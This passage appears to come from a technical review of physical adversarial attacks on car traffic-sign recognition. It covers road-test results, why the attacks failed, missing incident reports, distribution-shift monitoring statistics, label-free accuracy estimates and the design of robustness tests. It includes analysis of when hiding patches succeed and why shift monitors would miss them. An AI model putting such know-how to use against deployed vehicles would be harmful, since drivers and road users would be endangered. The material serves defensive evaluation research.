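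The arithmetic is simplest if the moments are independent. Suppose the car has $n$ chances to detect a sign on its approach. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a hiding attack suppresses the real sign at moment $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that a false sign fools the detector at that moment. Then

$$P(\text{hidden throughout})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i \qquad\qquad P(\text{false sign registered})=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)$$

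If the hiding attack must work at all ten moments and has a 90% chance at each, it succeeds overall with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A false sign that has a 10% chance at each moment but needs to work only once succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The hiding attack's success rate is nine times the false sign's on a single frame, but about half the false sign's on a car with memory.

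If both attacks have the same success rate at each moment, hiding a sign is never easier than creating a false one, and the two are equally hard only when there is effectively one moment. Wang and colleagues report that the gap can be 93.8 percentage points or more. Five independent moments at 50% each would produce a gap of that size, with the false sign succeeding about 97% of the time and the hiding attack about 3%. They also found that the usual measures, which consider only the detector, can differ from the success rate against the whole system by about 50 percentage points.

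Real frames are not independent, and this changes the result considerably. Suppose the hiding attack still averages 90%, but on half of the drives the light suits the pattern and it works at every moment, while on the other half it works at each moment with probability 80%. Overall success is then $(1+0.8^{10})/2$, or about 55%. The correlation between moments here is only about 0.11, much weaker than the 0.5 assumed earlier for frames in the same clip. For the false sign, suppose that it never works on half of the drives and works 20% of the time at each moment on the rest.

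| How the ten moments are related | Real sign hidden throughout (90% at each moment) | False sign registered at least once (10% at each moment) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 65% |
| Two equally common kinds of drive, correlation 0.11 | 55% | 45% |
| All succeed or fail together | 90% | 10% |

This correlation helps an attacker hide a sign but makes it harder to create a false one, so a tester who assumes independence will probably underestimate the threat of hidden signs and overestimate that of false ones. Counting whole approaches directly is better because the count already includes any correlation, but it requires many approaches, since each yields only a single yes or no.

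Whatever the correlation, a hiding attack succeeds overall at most as often as it does at its worst moment, and a false sign succeeds overall at least as often as it does at its best moment. If a hiding patch works 99% of the time at nine distances and 50% of the time at a tenth, its average is 94%, but the car will detect the sign on at least half of its approaches.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) similarly points out that hiding a person from a surveillance system in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers the person's identity from later frames. The paper recommends measuring whether a tracker keeps the right identity over time. A tracker's memory protects it against brief errors but can also prolong an error, and the review covers attacks that exploit this by making a tracker swap two people's identities or follow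 a false trajectory.

### Why the attacks failed

The results for individual cars suggest that memorisation explains at most part of their resistance to the attacks. The one car without memorisation resisted every attack it faced, and both successful attacks were on a car that does memorise signs. One car is a small sample, but something other than memory must have protected it. Wang and colleagues call memorisation one potential major factor.

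Distribution shift may also have contributed to the fall from 51.6% to 6.67%, but the study can't isolate its effect because the scene, the camera, the model and the system's logic all differed from the original experiments. The cars' makers don't disclose which detectors they use, so nobody outside the companies can rerun the test with the old model and the new camera.

A change of model alone could account for a large drop, as it did in the earlier digital experiments. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an older attack, one that Wang and colleagues had used, on eight open detectors. The test pasted the attack's pattern into 1,000 background scenes with random changes of size and angle. The pattern succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was made for and averaged about 5%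 on the other seven. This was a digital test of a false-sign pattern, so the figures don't explain any particular failure on the road.

Map data could be another cause. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* explains that cars may get the speed limit from a camera, satellite navigation, electronic maps or a combination of them. A car that relies on its map might show the correct limit even if a patch has fooled its camera. To the driver, this looks the same as a robust detector, but the protection would presumably disappear wherever the map is out of date.

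Memory also interacts with shift, so it is doubtful that the fall in attack success can be divided between them. For example, a patch might fail only at around 30 metres because the optimisation data contained few signs of that apparent size. A system without memory would detect the sign in a few frames and then lose it again, but one with memory would keep the detection until the car reached the sign. The hiding attack would then fail completely, which neither the shift nor the memory would have caused alone.

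Testers can still narrow down the causes by mounting a second camera near the car's own and running the surrogate detector on its recordings of the same passes. If the printed patch fools the surrogate in these recordings but does not fool the car, the failure probably comes from the car's camera, model or logic rather than from the scene or the printing. If the patch fails on the surrogate too, testers learn little about the car, because the attack had already failed before it reached the car's software.

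### Slow passes on sunny afternoons

Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph over about 50 metres. They tested between 1 and 4 pm on sunny days and used a meter to keep the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. Steady conditions make the cars easier to compare, but both the failures and the successes apply only to slow driving in bright daylight, not to dusk, rain, headlights or low sun behind the sign.

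At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and a camera recording 30 frames a second would capture about 670 frames. At 25 mph, the car takes less than 5 seconds and the camera would capture about 134 frames. If the car has memory, the extra frames at low speed give it more chances to detect a real sign, which makes hiding attacks look weaker than they would at normal speed. They also give a false sign more chances to register.

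This effect may be small. Consecutive frames at 5 mph are nearly identical, and a slow pass covers the same distances as a fast one, so speed may matter little if the result depends mostly on distance. Motion blur works in the other direction, because a slow car hardly blurs the pattern, while a faster one might smear away the detail the attack depends on. Only tests at road speed can settle which effect is larger, and they are harder to run safely.

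The small number of runs matters less for the overall result than for individual combinations. Three failures in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. If the 28 combinations shared one success rate and the runs were independent, the 84 failures would imply a rate of at most about 3.5%. It's therefore unlikely that most of these attacks work half the time, although one or two could still be much more dangerous than they appeared.

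Generalising to other cars is harder than either of these. Both successes were on the same model, so only one of the four models proved vulnerable. If the four were a random sample of car models, the true share of vulnerable models could be anywhere between about 1% and 81%. The researchers instead chose popular models, which makes the study more relevant to the cars on the road but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other models. Carmakers can also change a car's software after sale, so a result from one version may not hold for the next.

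### Other tests of commercial systems

A later test gives some support to the prediction that making a system detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one. Ma and colleagues tested two commercial systems from leading brands, placing false signs either directly ahead of the car or off to the side. One car faced a false speed limit sign and the other a false "children crossing" sign. They drove past each arrangement ten times, again on a sunny afternoon, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away to clear its memory. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs.

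This rate is far higher than the 6.67% in the earlier study, but the attack and the measure of success both differed. Ma and colleagues designed their attack to work on unfamiliar models, and in their digital tests it averaged 82.7% over eight detectors, far better than the older attacks. They also counted a run as a success if the car recognised the false sign at all, a measure that favours this kind of attack. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the new method from that of the easier goal. It does show that a closed commercial system isn't safe merely because older attacks failed on it.

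A false symbol on the dashboard also doesn't necessarily mean that the car will brake. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where their false stop sign stopped the car in all ten runs and three older patterns never did. They attribute the difference mainly to range. In physical tests with one open detector, the new pattern worked from as far as 30 metres and an older one only from about 15, which left the simulated car too little time to react. A single detection may be enough to store a sign in memory, but it has to come early to affect the driving.

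Road tests of commercial vehicles remain rare, likely because of cost and access. A researcher can download a detector in minutes but has to buy or rent a car and find a safe place to drive it. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) criticises earlier studies for measuring success on models in isolation. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) adds that most research on attacks leaves out safety mechanisms that cars already have, such as automatic emergency braking. It tested these mechanisms only in simulation, so their effect in actual vehicles remains uncertain. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested only open models, though its findings were reported to car and camera manufacturers.

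### Incidents and the missing reports

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone using an adversarial perturbation on a sign to attack a car in ordinary use. But cars also misread signs and disobey traffic rules without any attacker, and these errors affect how much can be inferred from the lack of reports.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, drove three production cars just over 4,500 miles and checked their speed limit displays. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, the cars showed the correct limit for 91.3% to 98.4% of the distance, and all three met the European Union's requirement of 90%. When Thatcham counted only the moments when the limit changed, accuracy fell to between 74.3% and 90.3%. The distance figure is higher because it includes every mile driven after the display has corrected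 itself. Like the share of frames in which an attack works, it averages over a whole drive and can hide errors at the moments that matter.

Even the best of the three cars would get about 97 of every 1,000 limit changes wrong. Ten successful attacks among those 1,000 changes would raise the total to about 106, but chance alone typically moves such a count by about nine in either direction, so counting errors would not reveal the attacks. The individual errors might not look suspicious either, because the cars in Thatcham's test several times displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, including 5 mph and 100 mph, with no attacker involved. A driver whose car braked because of a maliciously planted 5 mph sign could reasonably blame an ordinary fault.

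Investigators look into more serious failures, but outsiders may not learn the cause from their findings. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo robotaxis on 9 November 2026. The regulator wanted to know whether a software update under a December 2025 recall had fixed a defect that could make the cars pass school buses with their red lights flashing or stop arms extended. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the vehicles.

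The defect could make cars pass a bus after slowing or stopping. This suggests that the detector had found something and a later stage went wrong, though the public description is too brief to be sure. It contains no evidence of an attack. The case mainly shows that a regulator can learn of a visible, repeated failure in a closely watched fleet, and that a repair may need to be checked on the road.

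*PaniCar* (2025) examined whether flashing emergency lights confuse object detectors, a possible factor in 16 crashes of Tesla cars into parked emergency vehicles. The cars' camera footage from before the crashes and the output of their detectors are not available online, so the researchers recorded their own video with commercial driver-assistance systems and analysed it with four widely used detectors. They say that the findings still need to be checked on Tesla's detectors, and that it is unclear why radar did not prevent the crashes. If outsiders can't establish what a detector output in 16 known crashes, they have little chance of recognising an attack that nobody suspected.

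An attack enters the public record only if someone attempts it, it succeeds or at least leaves a trace, and someone recognises and reports it. A lack of reports could mean that any of these steps is rare. If investigators correctly identified one successful attack in a hundred, there would still be a 5% chance that none came to light after about 300 successful attacks. Attempts may well be rare too, because a vandal can achieve much the same effect by removing or covering a stop sign, which also works on human drivers.

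The lack of reports is reasonable evidence against frequent attacks that cause obvious crashes, since police, insurers and regulators would probably have noticed a pattern. It provides almost no evidence about how well cars resist perturbations, because the number of attempts is unknown. A hundred recorded attempts without a success would be much stronger evidence of resistance.

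## Measuring shift in deployed perception

A road test shows whether an attack fooled a car, but not how much the car's camera frames differed from the images used to prepare the attack. Anyone with the camera's recordings can estimate that difference. Operators already have a reason to do so, because shift also causes ordinary errors and they rarely have the labelled road frames needed to count them. Most monitoring methods were developed for this problem, so applying them to attacks takes some care.

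### From frames to an alarm

The usual procedure compares recent frames from the deployment feed with a reference window, a set of frames that represents known conditions. An operator who wants to know whether a detector still works as it did in testing should use frames from the developer's tests as the reference, but to find out whether an attack result still applies, a tester should use the frames on which the attack was measured. Monitoring systems normally use the developer's test frames, so their alarms may be of little use for judging whether an attack result still applies.

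The reference can stay fixed or move with the feed. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used both kinds, on different data, in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. A moving reference is the window just before the one being tested, so it reveals a sudden change, such as a knock to the camera, but may miss a slow one, such as dirt building up on the lens. A fixed reference can reveal both, but one recorded only in daytime will cause an alarm every evening.

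Software then reduces each frame to features, a short list of numbers. These can be simple, such as average brightness and sharpness, or they can be the internal activations of a neural network. A network trained to name objects learns to ignore lighting and blur, which a shift monitor needs to measure, so the choice of layer matters. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) got slightly better shift detection from the sixth block of an image network than from the eleventh.

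Finally, the software computes a statistic for the difference between the windows and raises an alarm if the statistic passes a threshold. The threshold determines the false-alarm rate, which is the share of comparisons that cause an alarm when nothing has changed. At a rate of 5%, a system that makes one comparison a minute would raise about 72 false alarms a day. Testing many features raises the overall rate, so with 64 independent features and a 5% rate for each, about 96% of comparisons would produce at least one false alarm. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% rate by the number of features, which also makes real changes harder to detect.

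Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that a monitor without labels cannot detect pure concept shift, because the images stay the same.

### Comparing two windows

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares one feature at a time. Let $F(z)$ be the share of reference frames whose feature value is at most $z$, and $G(z)$ the same share for recent frames. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

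$$D=\sup_z|F(z)-G(z)|$$

If half of the reference frames have a brightness below 100 but only a fifth of the recent frames do, $D$ is at least 0.3. For windows of $n$ and $m$ independent frames, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$.

Looking at features separately can miss a change in how they vary together. Suppose bright frames used to be sharp and dark ones blurred, and a fault reverses this. The share of bright frames and the share of sharp frames could both stay the same, so checking each feature separately would not detect the change.

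Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two frames are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which equals 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones. With $n$ reference frames $x_i$ and $n$ recent frames $y_i$, the usual estimate is

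$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each window, and the last is twice the average similarity between the windows. If both windows come from the same distribution, the terms cancel except for sampling error. The scale $\sigma$ matters because a very large value makes all frames look alike and a very small one makes them all look different.

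To set the threshold for MMD, the software can pool the frames from the two windows, divide them at random into two new groups, and recompute the statistic. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. This is valid only if the frames are interchangeable when nothing has changed, and neighbouring video frames are not interchangeable because they are correlated. Shuffling whole clips avoids the problem but requires at least four clips in each window for a 5% test. With three, there are only 20 ways to divide the six clips, and swapping the two groups gives the same statistic, so the lowest possible false-alarm rate is 10%.

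The classifier two-sample test trains a model to tell reference frames from recent ones and measures its accuracy on frames held back from training. If nothing has changed, the model can only guess, and its accuracy should be close to 50%. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, give the link to total variation distance. For equal numbers of frames from each source, a classifier with true accuracy $a$ above one half shows that

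$$d_{TV}\ge 2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)$$

with equality for the best possible classifier.

The classifier's accuracy is often more informative than a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. Lu, Wang and colleagues tested a slight shift and a large one on artificial data. Both gave a p-value of 0.012, the lowest possible with the number of shuffles they used, but the classifier's accuracy was 53.1% for the slight shift and 64.9% for the large one.

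*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) is the historical baseline for images. It combined several ways of reducing images to features with several two-sample tests, and applied various kinds of shift to different fractions of the data. Two-sample tests on features from a pre-trained classifier detected the shifts best. Rabanser and colleagues reported that training a model to tell the two data sources apart was more useful for describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful. When Pullu and colleagues reran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and MMD tests, their detection rates differed from the published ones by only 0.03 to 0.05 on average, so the results seem reliable. But the images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are collections of separate handwritten digits and small pictures. A camera feed is harder to test because its frames depend on one another.

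Pullu and colleagues also found that a monitor can fail by raising an alarm on every window. The feature-by-feature Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did this on a table of 137.5 million records from an online shop, whether or not they had added a shift. This happened because some columns behaved like identification numbers, and the two samples covered different ranges of them. A clock or frame counter in the corner of a video could cause the same problem, since it differs between any two windows.

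### False alarms from frame brightness

Suppose an operator monitors average frame brightness with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, using 200 frames in each window. If the frames are independent, the 5% threshold is $1.36\sqrt{2/200}$, or about 0.14. If they are so correlated that each window has an effective sample size of only 20, the threshold should be $1.36\sqrt{2/20}$, or about 0.43.

An operator who treats the frames as independent will set the threshold at 0.14 and get far more than 5% false alarms. In an extreme case, the brightness stays constant for ten frames at a time and then jumps to an unrelated value. Each window then contains 20 distinct readings, and two windows from the same conditions differ by more than 0.14 about 98% of the time. The monitor would sound almost constantly, so its users would soon ignore it.

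The higher threshold fixes the false alarms but makes the monitor much less sensitive. If brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 on the usual 0–255 scale, a change of about 10 in the average produces a true gap of 0.14. A gap of 0.43 requires a change of about 34, which is more than a passing cloud would normally cause.

Even an effective size of 20 may be too high, because 200 consecutive frames at 30 frames a second cover less than seven seconds. It would be better to spread the frames over several drives. The correction is also only approximate, because very dark frames may cluster in time more than frames of average brightness do, which would give different parts of the distribution different effective sizes.

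### Monitoring frame by frame

A monitor that runs for months must limit the chance of raising even one false alarm in that time, not just the false alarm rate per comparison. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) limits this chance with a test that works like a fair betting game.

At each step, a small neural network receives two images in random order, one from a stored set of old images and one new. It guesses which is newer, then trains further on the new image. If nothing has changed, the guess is right exactly half the time, however good the network is. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by about 1.46 after each correct guess and by about 0.54 after each wrong one. These factors average 1, so without a shift the score has no tendency to rise. In general, after $n$ guesses of which $S_n$ were correct, the score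 is

$$M_n=\frac{e^{S_n}}{\left((1+e)/2\right)^n}$$

The chance that such a score ever reaches a value $C$ is at most $1/C$, by a standard theorem. If the alarm is set at 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitor runs.

The alarm can go off after 13 guesses at the earliest, if all of them are correct. In the long run, the score grows only if the network is right more than about 62% of the time, so these settings would probably miss a mild shift that the network recognises 55% or 60% of the time.

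Luo and colleagues tried the test in a flight simulator, where an aircraft steered along a runway using a camera mounted on its outside. They tilted the camera slightly, as if something had knocked it. In separate checks, this tilt made the aircraft run off the runway. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 trials with the tilt, after 21.8 steps on average, and in none of 100 trials without it. Another 300 trials without any shift produced two false alarms (0.67%), which is within the guarantee.

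Each step used one random image from a taxi run of about 30, because images from the same run are too closely related to count as separate evidence. The average delay was therefore about 22 taxi runs, not 22 frames. For a car, this might mean 22 drives, which a fleet could collect in a day. But cars in the same city share their weather, so their drives would not be fully independent either.

This method works well on gradual changes. When the simulated light changed slowly from afternoon to night, the alarm came after 14.5 steps on average, compared with 37.4 and 161.2 for two older sequential methods. In a test with a real robot that used a camera to dock, Luo and colleagues covered a little more of the docking target after every attempt. The alarm came at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. This was a single sequence, but it shows that monitoring the images can give warning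 before the system fails.

### Bad weather, different regions and aerial images

Recent studies have tested conditions closer to real driving. Gabetni and colleagues tested whether software could identify images taken in adverse conditions in ACDC, a collection of driving scenes in normal and adverse weather and light. Their method starts with images known to be normal and an unlabelled pool containing both kinds. It labels the pool's images most similar to the normal set as normal and the least similar as shifted, then repeats the comparison with these new examples. It stops when a measure of variety in the shifted group starts to fall, which suggests that normal images are entering the group. It then trains a classifier on the resulting labels.

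The method scored 82.83% AUROC on ACDC. This is the probability that a random adverse picture gets a higher shift score than a random normal one, so 50% would be chance. AUROC alone does not determine how many adverse pictures the method would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate. If the scores for both kinds of picture followed bell curves of equal width, the method would catch only about 38% of adverse pictures at a 5% false-alarm rate. Averaging the scores of 16 independent pictures would raise this to over 99%, so a score too weak to judge one frame can still detect lasting conditions, such as a morning of fog.

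This works only if the unlabelled pool contains shifted pictures, which is a problem on the first foggy day in a new city, when the pool may have few foggy pictures. On a set of benchmarks derived from ImageNet, the average AUROC was 98.2% when half of the pool was shifted and 91.6% when only 5% was. Most of the methods that Gabetni and colleagues compared on these benchmarks also detected slight shifts less well than large ones.

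Lu, Wang and colleagues measured how much conditions vary in real road tests of self-driving cars. They kept the driving software version fixed and trained classifiers to tell apart drives from different weeks in the same region, then drives from different regions in the same week. Accuracy was 53.3% across weeks and 66.5% across regions, which corresponds to total variation distances of at least about 0.07 and 0.33. The causes of the small differences between weeks included more U-turns on the test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary changes to the road.

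These classifiers took as input logs of the positions, speeds and types of nearby vehicles, along with the shape of the road, condensed into 64 numbers per scene, rather than camera frames. Fog would affect these inputs only if it changed how people drove. Still, the results suggest that a change of place matters more than a change of week. If the camera frames from two regions differed by 0.33, an attack that succeeded on 90% of frames in one region would in theory succeed on at least 57% in the other, before any allowance for sampling error.

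*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares ready-made monitoring tools on aerial photographs. Almansour and Tonguz trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on two others with the same kinds of scene. Accuracy fell in every case, by about 5 to 14 percentage points. They then used eight tests from two software libraries to compare windows of 16, 32 or 64 new photographs with the original data.

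The tests generally detected the shift more often with larger windows. In the main experiment, the Cramér-von Mises test, a relative of Kolmogorov-Smirnov, did well even with windows of 16 photographs, while a test based on the Hellinger distance detected little until the window grew. The tests ranked differently across classifiers and datasets, so a good result on one kind of image is weak evidence for another. The main results also don't measure false alarms, because they cover only shifted windows, where a test that always raised an alarm would score perfectly.

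Almansour and Tonguz also tried six methods that score one photograph at a time. Most took less than a millisecond, but their AUROC was 0.713 to 0.773. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the shifted photographs, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the normal ones. Detection is much better when the system waits for a window, but a car might need to drive for an hour to collect as much information as 64 separate photographs.

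### Estimating accuracy without labels

A shift alarm doesn't show whether the detector has become worse, so several researchers have tried to estimate accuracy directly from the detector's behaviour. They assume that good detections stay stable when something irrelevant changes.

In *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a detector twice on each image, once normally and once with some of its internal values randomly set to zero, and matched the boxes from the two runs. The more the matched boxes overlap, the higher the box stability score. To estimate mAP from the score, they needed labelled data from elsewhere. They altered copies of nine labelled vehicle datasets, for example by changing the brightness or rotating the images, and fitted a straight line relating stability to mAP. They then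 estimated mAP on a tenth dataset without using its labels, and repeated the process, leaving out each of the ten datasets in turn.

They compared box stability with other methods, including the Fréchet distance, which measures shift by comparing the averages and spreads of two sets of network features. The table adds a simple baseline, calculated from their published mAP figures, that always predicts the average mAP of the other datasets.

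| Method | Average error for vehicles (mAP points) | Average error for pedestrians (mAP points) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average of the other datasets | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Fréchet distance between features | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Share of boxes above a confidence threshold | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Box stability | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Box stability was the most accurate for both pedestrians and vehicles. The shift measure helped for pedestrians but did worse than a constant guess for vehicles, so the size of a shift is an unreliable guide even to ordinary accuracy. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is expected, since a detector's performance also depends on object size, occlusion and background clutter.

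Box stability tracks accuracy over a set of images, and about 50 were enough in one test, but Yang and colleagues found only a weak relation for single images. It may also fail when the detector's mAP is as low as 1% or 2%, because a detector that misses nearly everything leaves almost no boxes to compare.

*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how consistently a detector places its boxes across nine versions of the same image, with slight changes in brightness, contrast, colour, blur, sharpness or noise. None of these changes moves an object, so a reliable detector should draw its boxes in the same places each time. For every pair of versions, the method matches the boxes and averages the overlap of the matched ones, ignoring overlaps of 0.5 or less. The final score is the average over all pairs. The method needs no access to the detector's internals,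 but running the detector nine times took about 265 milliseconds per image on a powerful processor, which is too slow for every frame of a live feed.

The researchers used the consensus score to pick the better of two detectors on each of 1,000 street images, then checked its picks against the F1 score, a standard measure that uses labels to count missed objects and false detections. They excluded 870 images because the two detectors' F1 scores or consensus scores were too close. On the remaining 130 images, the consensus score agreed with the F1 score 95.4% of the time. Where the F1 score clearly favoured one detector, the consensus score gave a clear answer only about 36% of the time.

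The abstract reports over 90% agreement with three label-based measures, but for this pair of detectors agreement was 88.9% on the second measure and 76.4% on the third. Agreement with F1 fell to 73.3% when a barely trained detector was compared with a well-trained one, which should have been an easy comparison. But simpler signals did much worse. The detector's average confidence agreed with F1 only 55% of the time, slightly better than chance.

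A more basic problem is that a detector can make the same mistake every time. Manoharan and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one object that the detector finds with probability $p$ in each version. The chance that two versions agree is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

This is 82% whether the detector finds the object 90% of the time or 10% of the time. The proof that better detectors score higher therefore assumes that both detectors are right more than half the time. The working version of the score gives zero when neither image has any boxes, which helps if the scene contains a single object but not on a busy street. If the detector finds five cars with an average overlap of 0.9 and misses a stop sign in all nine versions, the score is 0.9, exactly as if the sign were not there. A wrong label doesn't lower the score either, because the score compares only box positions.

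A detector normally proposes many overlapping candidate boxes and keeps the most confident one in each place. Yoo and colleagues found that mAP tended to be lower when candidates agreed closely around a low-confidence box, probably because the detector was repeatedly picking out a spot with no object in it. They also found that mAP tended to be higher when a confident box had many other confident candidates around it. They combine the two signals and report that the result estimates mAP better than box stability does, using a single run of the detector.

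### What shift measures can predict about attacks

All three two-sample statistics are symmetric, so swapping the two windows gives the same value. Attack success, however, depends on the direction of the shift. In the camera experiments by Phan and colleagues, perturbations made for an image processor with noise smoothing nearly always worked on a processor without it, but perturbations made for the processor without smoothing failed more than half the time on the one with it. No symmetric measure of the distance between the two sets of images could have predicted both results, because it would give the same value in both directions.

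The size of a shift also does not reliably predict whether an attack will still work. The infrared pattern made by van Lier and colleagues worked despite large changes in distance, and the generators that Naseer and colleagues trained on paintings still worked on photographs. But a change of image processor, which might leave a scene looking much the same to a person, stopped most perturbations from working. An attack's success depends on whether the shift affects the particular details that the perturbation relies on, and a general measure of shift gives equal weight to details irrelevant to the attack.

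A shift monitor is also a poor detector of the attack itself. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers about 0.13% of a frame of 1280 by 960. Even if it turned that area from black to white, the frame's average brightness would rise by only a third of one level out of 255. Features from a neural network might change more, since a patch is designed to disturb them, but the patch is visible only briefly. If a car passes it in five seconds during an hour's drive, it appears in about 0.14% of the frames. For any feature, altering that share of a window can change the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic by at most 0.0014, about a hundredth of the threshold in the brightness example. Similarly, the two large-scale methods that Pullu and colleagues tested could not reliably detect changes that affected 0.29% to 0.57% of records.

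Stability scores could be most likely to expose the attacks that matter least in practice. Transformation averaging makes a perturbation survive changes in brightness, contrast and blur, and the consensus score checks whether the detector's output stays the same under very similar changes. An attack prepared with transformation averaging would therefore tend to cause the same error in every altered version and leave the score high, while a fragile attack that worked in only some versions might lower it. None of the three papers on label-free estimates reports testing this on adversarial patches.

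The monitoring studies described here also don't relate a measured shift to attack success. Some relate it to ordinary accuracy, but the vehicle results there were discouraging, so it is unclear how well any of these measures would predict an attack's success on a new feed.

A researcher could test this by keeping one detector and one perturbation fixed, collecting frames under many conditions, and measuring both the shift from the optimisation data and the attack success rate in each condition. The sample size would be the number of conditions, not frames. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level with ten conditions, or about 0.36 with 30. The researcher would also need to vary one thing at a time, because a correlation across different cameras, places and weather could be due to the camera alone.

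Until someone has done this, the most useful response to an alarm is probably to repeat the attack test on frames from the new conditions. Those frames can also help a developer choose new training data. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because the camera's software may have changed in a way that affects the perturbation but not the chosen features.

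## Broader data for robustness tests

A robustness test measures how well a system withstands an attack on the images the tester chose, and that choice can make the system look more or less robust than it is. Suppose a tester optimises a patch on midday frames from one street, then tries it on a system that works at dusk in another town. The patch fails and the system passes, although an attacker who had collected dusk frames might have done much better. Unrealistic images can have the opposite effect, because a patch that keeps its full colours on a dim sign, or faces the camera when the sign does not, can fool a detector that a real patch would not fool.

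*AdvScene* measured both errors in one experiment. The researchers attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and took about 300 photographs of each scene. They also rebuilt each scene in 3D from photographs taken without the patch, and rendered the patch from the same camera positions. For comparison, they tilted a flat image of the patch and pasted it into the rendered scene. The target was an image classifier. Some of the attack success rates were:

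| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | Flat overlay | Patch in reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| 3 m or more, 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All photographs | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The flat overlay made the classifier look far too weak from close up and to the side, and too robust from farther away. The reconstruction was much more accurate at short range. The paper reports 99.3% agreement with the photographs, but this figure compares overall averages, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. Across the eight combinations of distance and angle in the full results, the average error was about 6 points for the reconstruction and 19 for the overlay. Beyond 3 metres the overlay was the more accurate of the two,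 which is a concern for road tests because cars need to read signs from much farther away.

### Four ways to broaden a test

| Method | What the tester can vary | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | Angle, size, colour, blur and noise | New scenes, and how a real surface looks from the side | Computing time |
| Images from several sites and cameras | Real places, light, weather and equipment | Combinations that nobody recorded | Travel, staff, permits and labelling |
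| Simulated scenes | Camera path, weather, light and objects | The actual site and camera | Building the scenes and checking them against reality |
| Scenes reconstructed from footage | Viewpoint, distance and framing in a real place | Changes in light or weather, and moving objects | Many photographs of every site, plus matched photographs as a check |

Random transformations are the easiest method, but they cover only the changes the tester thinks of. In *AdvScene*, patches optimised without any transformations hardly worked away from the original viewpoint, so almost any system would pass a test that used them. Varying the geometry improved the patches most, while blur, noise and compression alone did almost nothing. Similarly, random colour changes and noise made no clear difference in REAP.

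Simulation lets researchers test many more conditions. *ALLUDE* sampled 100 of 5,400 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method. It excluded 14 in which the detector missed the object even without an attack. The attack succeeded in 40 of the remaining 86, or 46.5%. Counting the 14 as successes would have raised the rate to 54%.

The camera's path made a significant difference. Attacks succeeded in 78% of cases with a fixed, raised camera and in 20% with a camera that flew over the object. Weather had no significant effect, but the researchers had optimised each texture for the weather in which they tested it, so this result doesn't show whether a texture made for sunshine would work in fog.

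A second experiment in *ALLUDE* kept the textures fixed and shows why a test needs a random pattern as a control. With a stationary camera, the paper's optimised texture hid a car from one detector in all nine kinds of weather. But a random texture reduced the detector's mAP from 1 to 0.10 or less in five of the nine, including night and heavy fog, so in those conditions an unusual texture was nearly enough to hide the car. With the three moving cameras, the optimised texture did no better than the random one.

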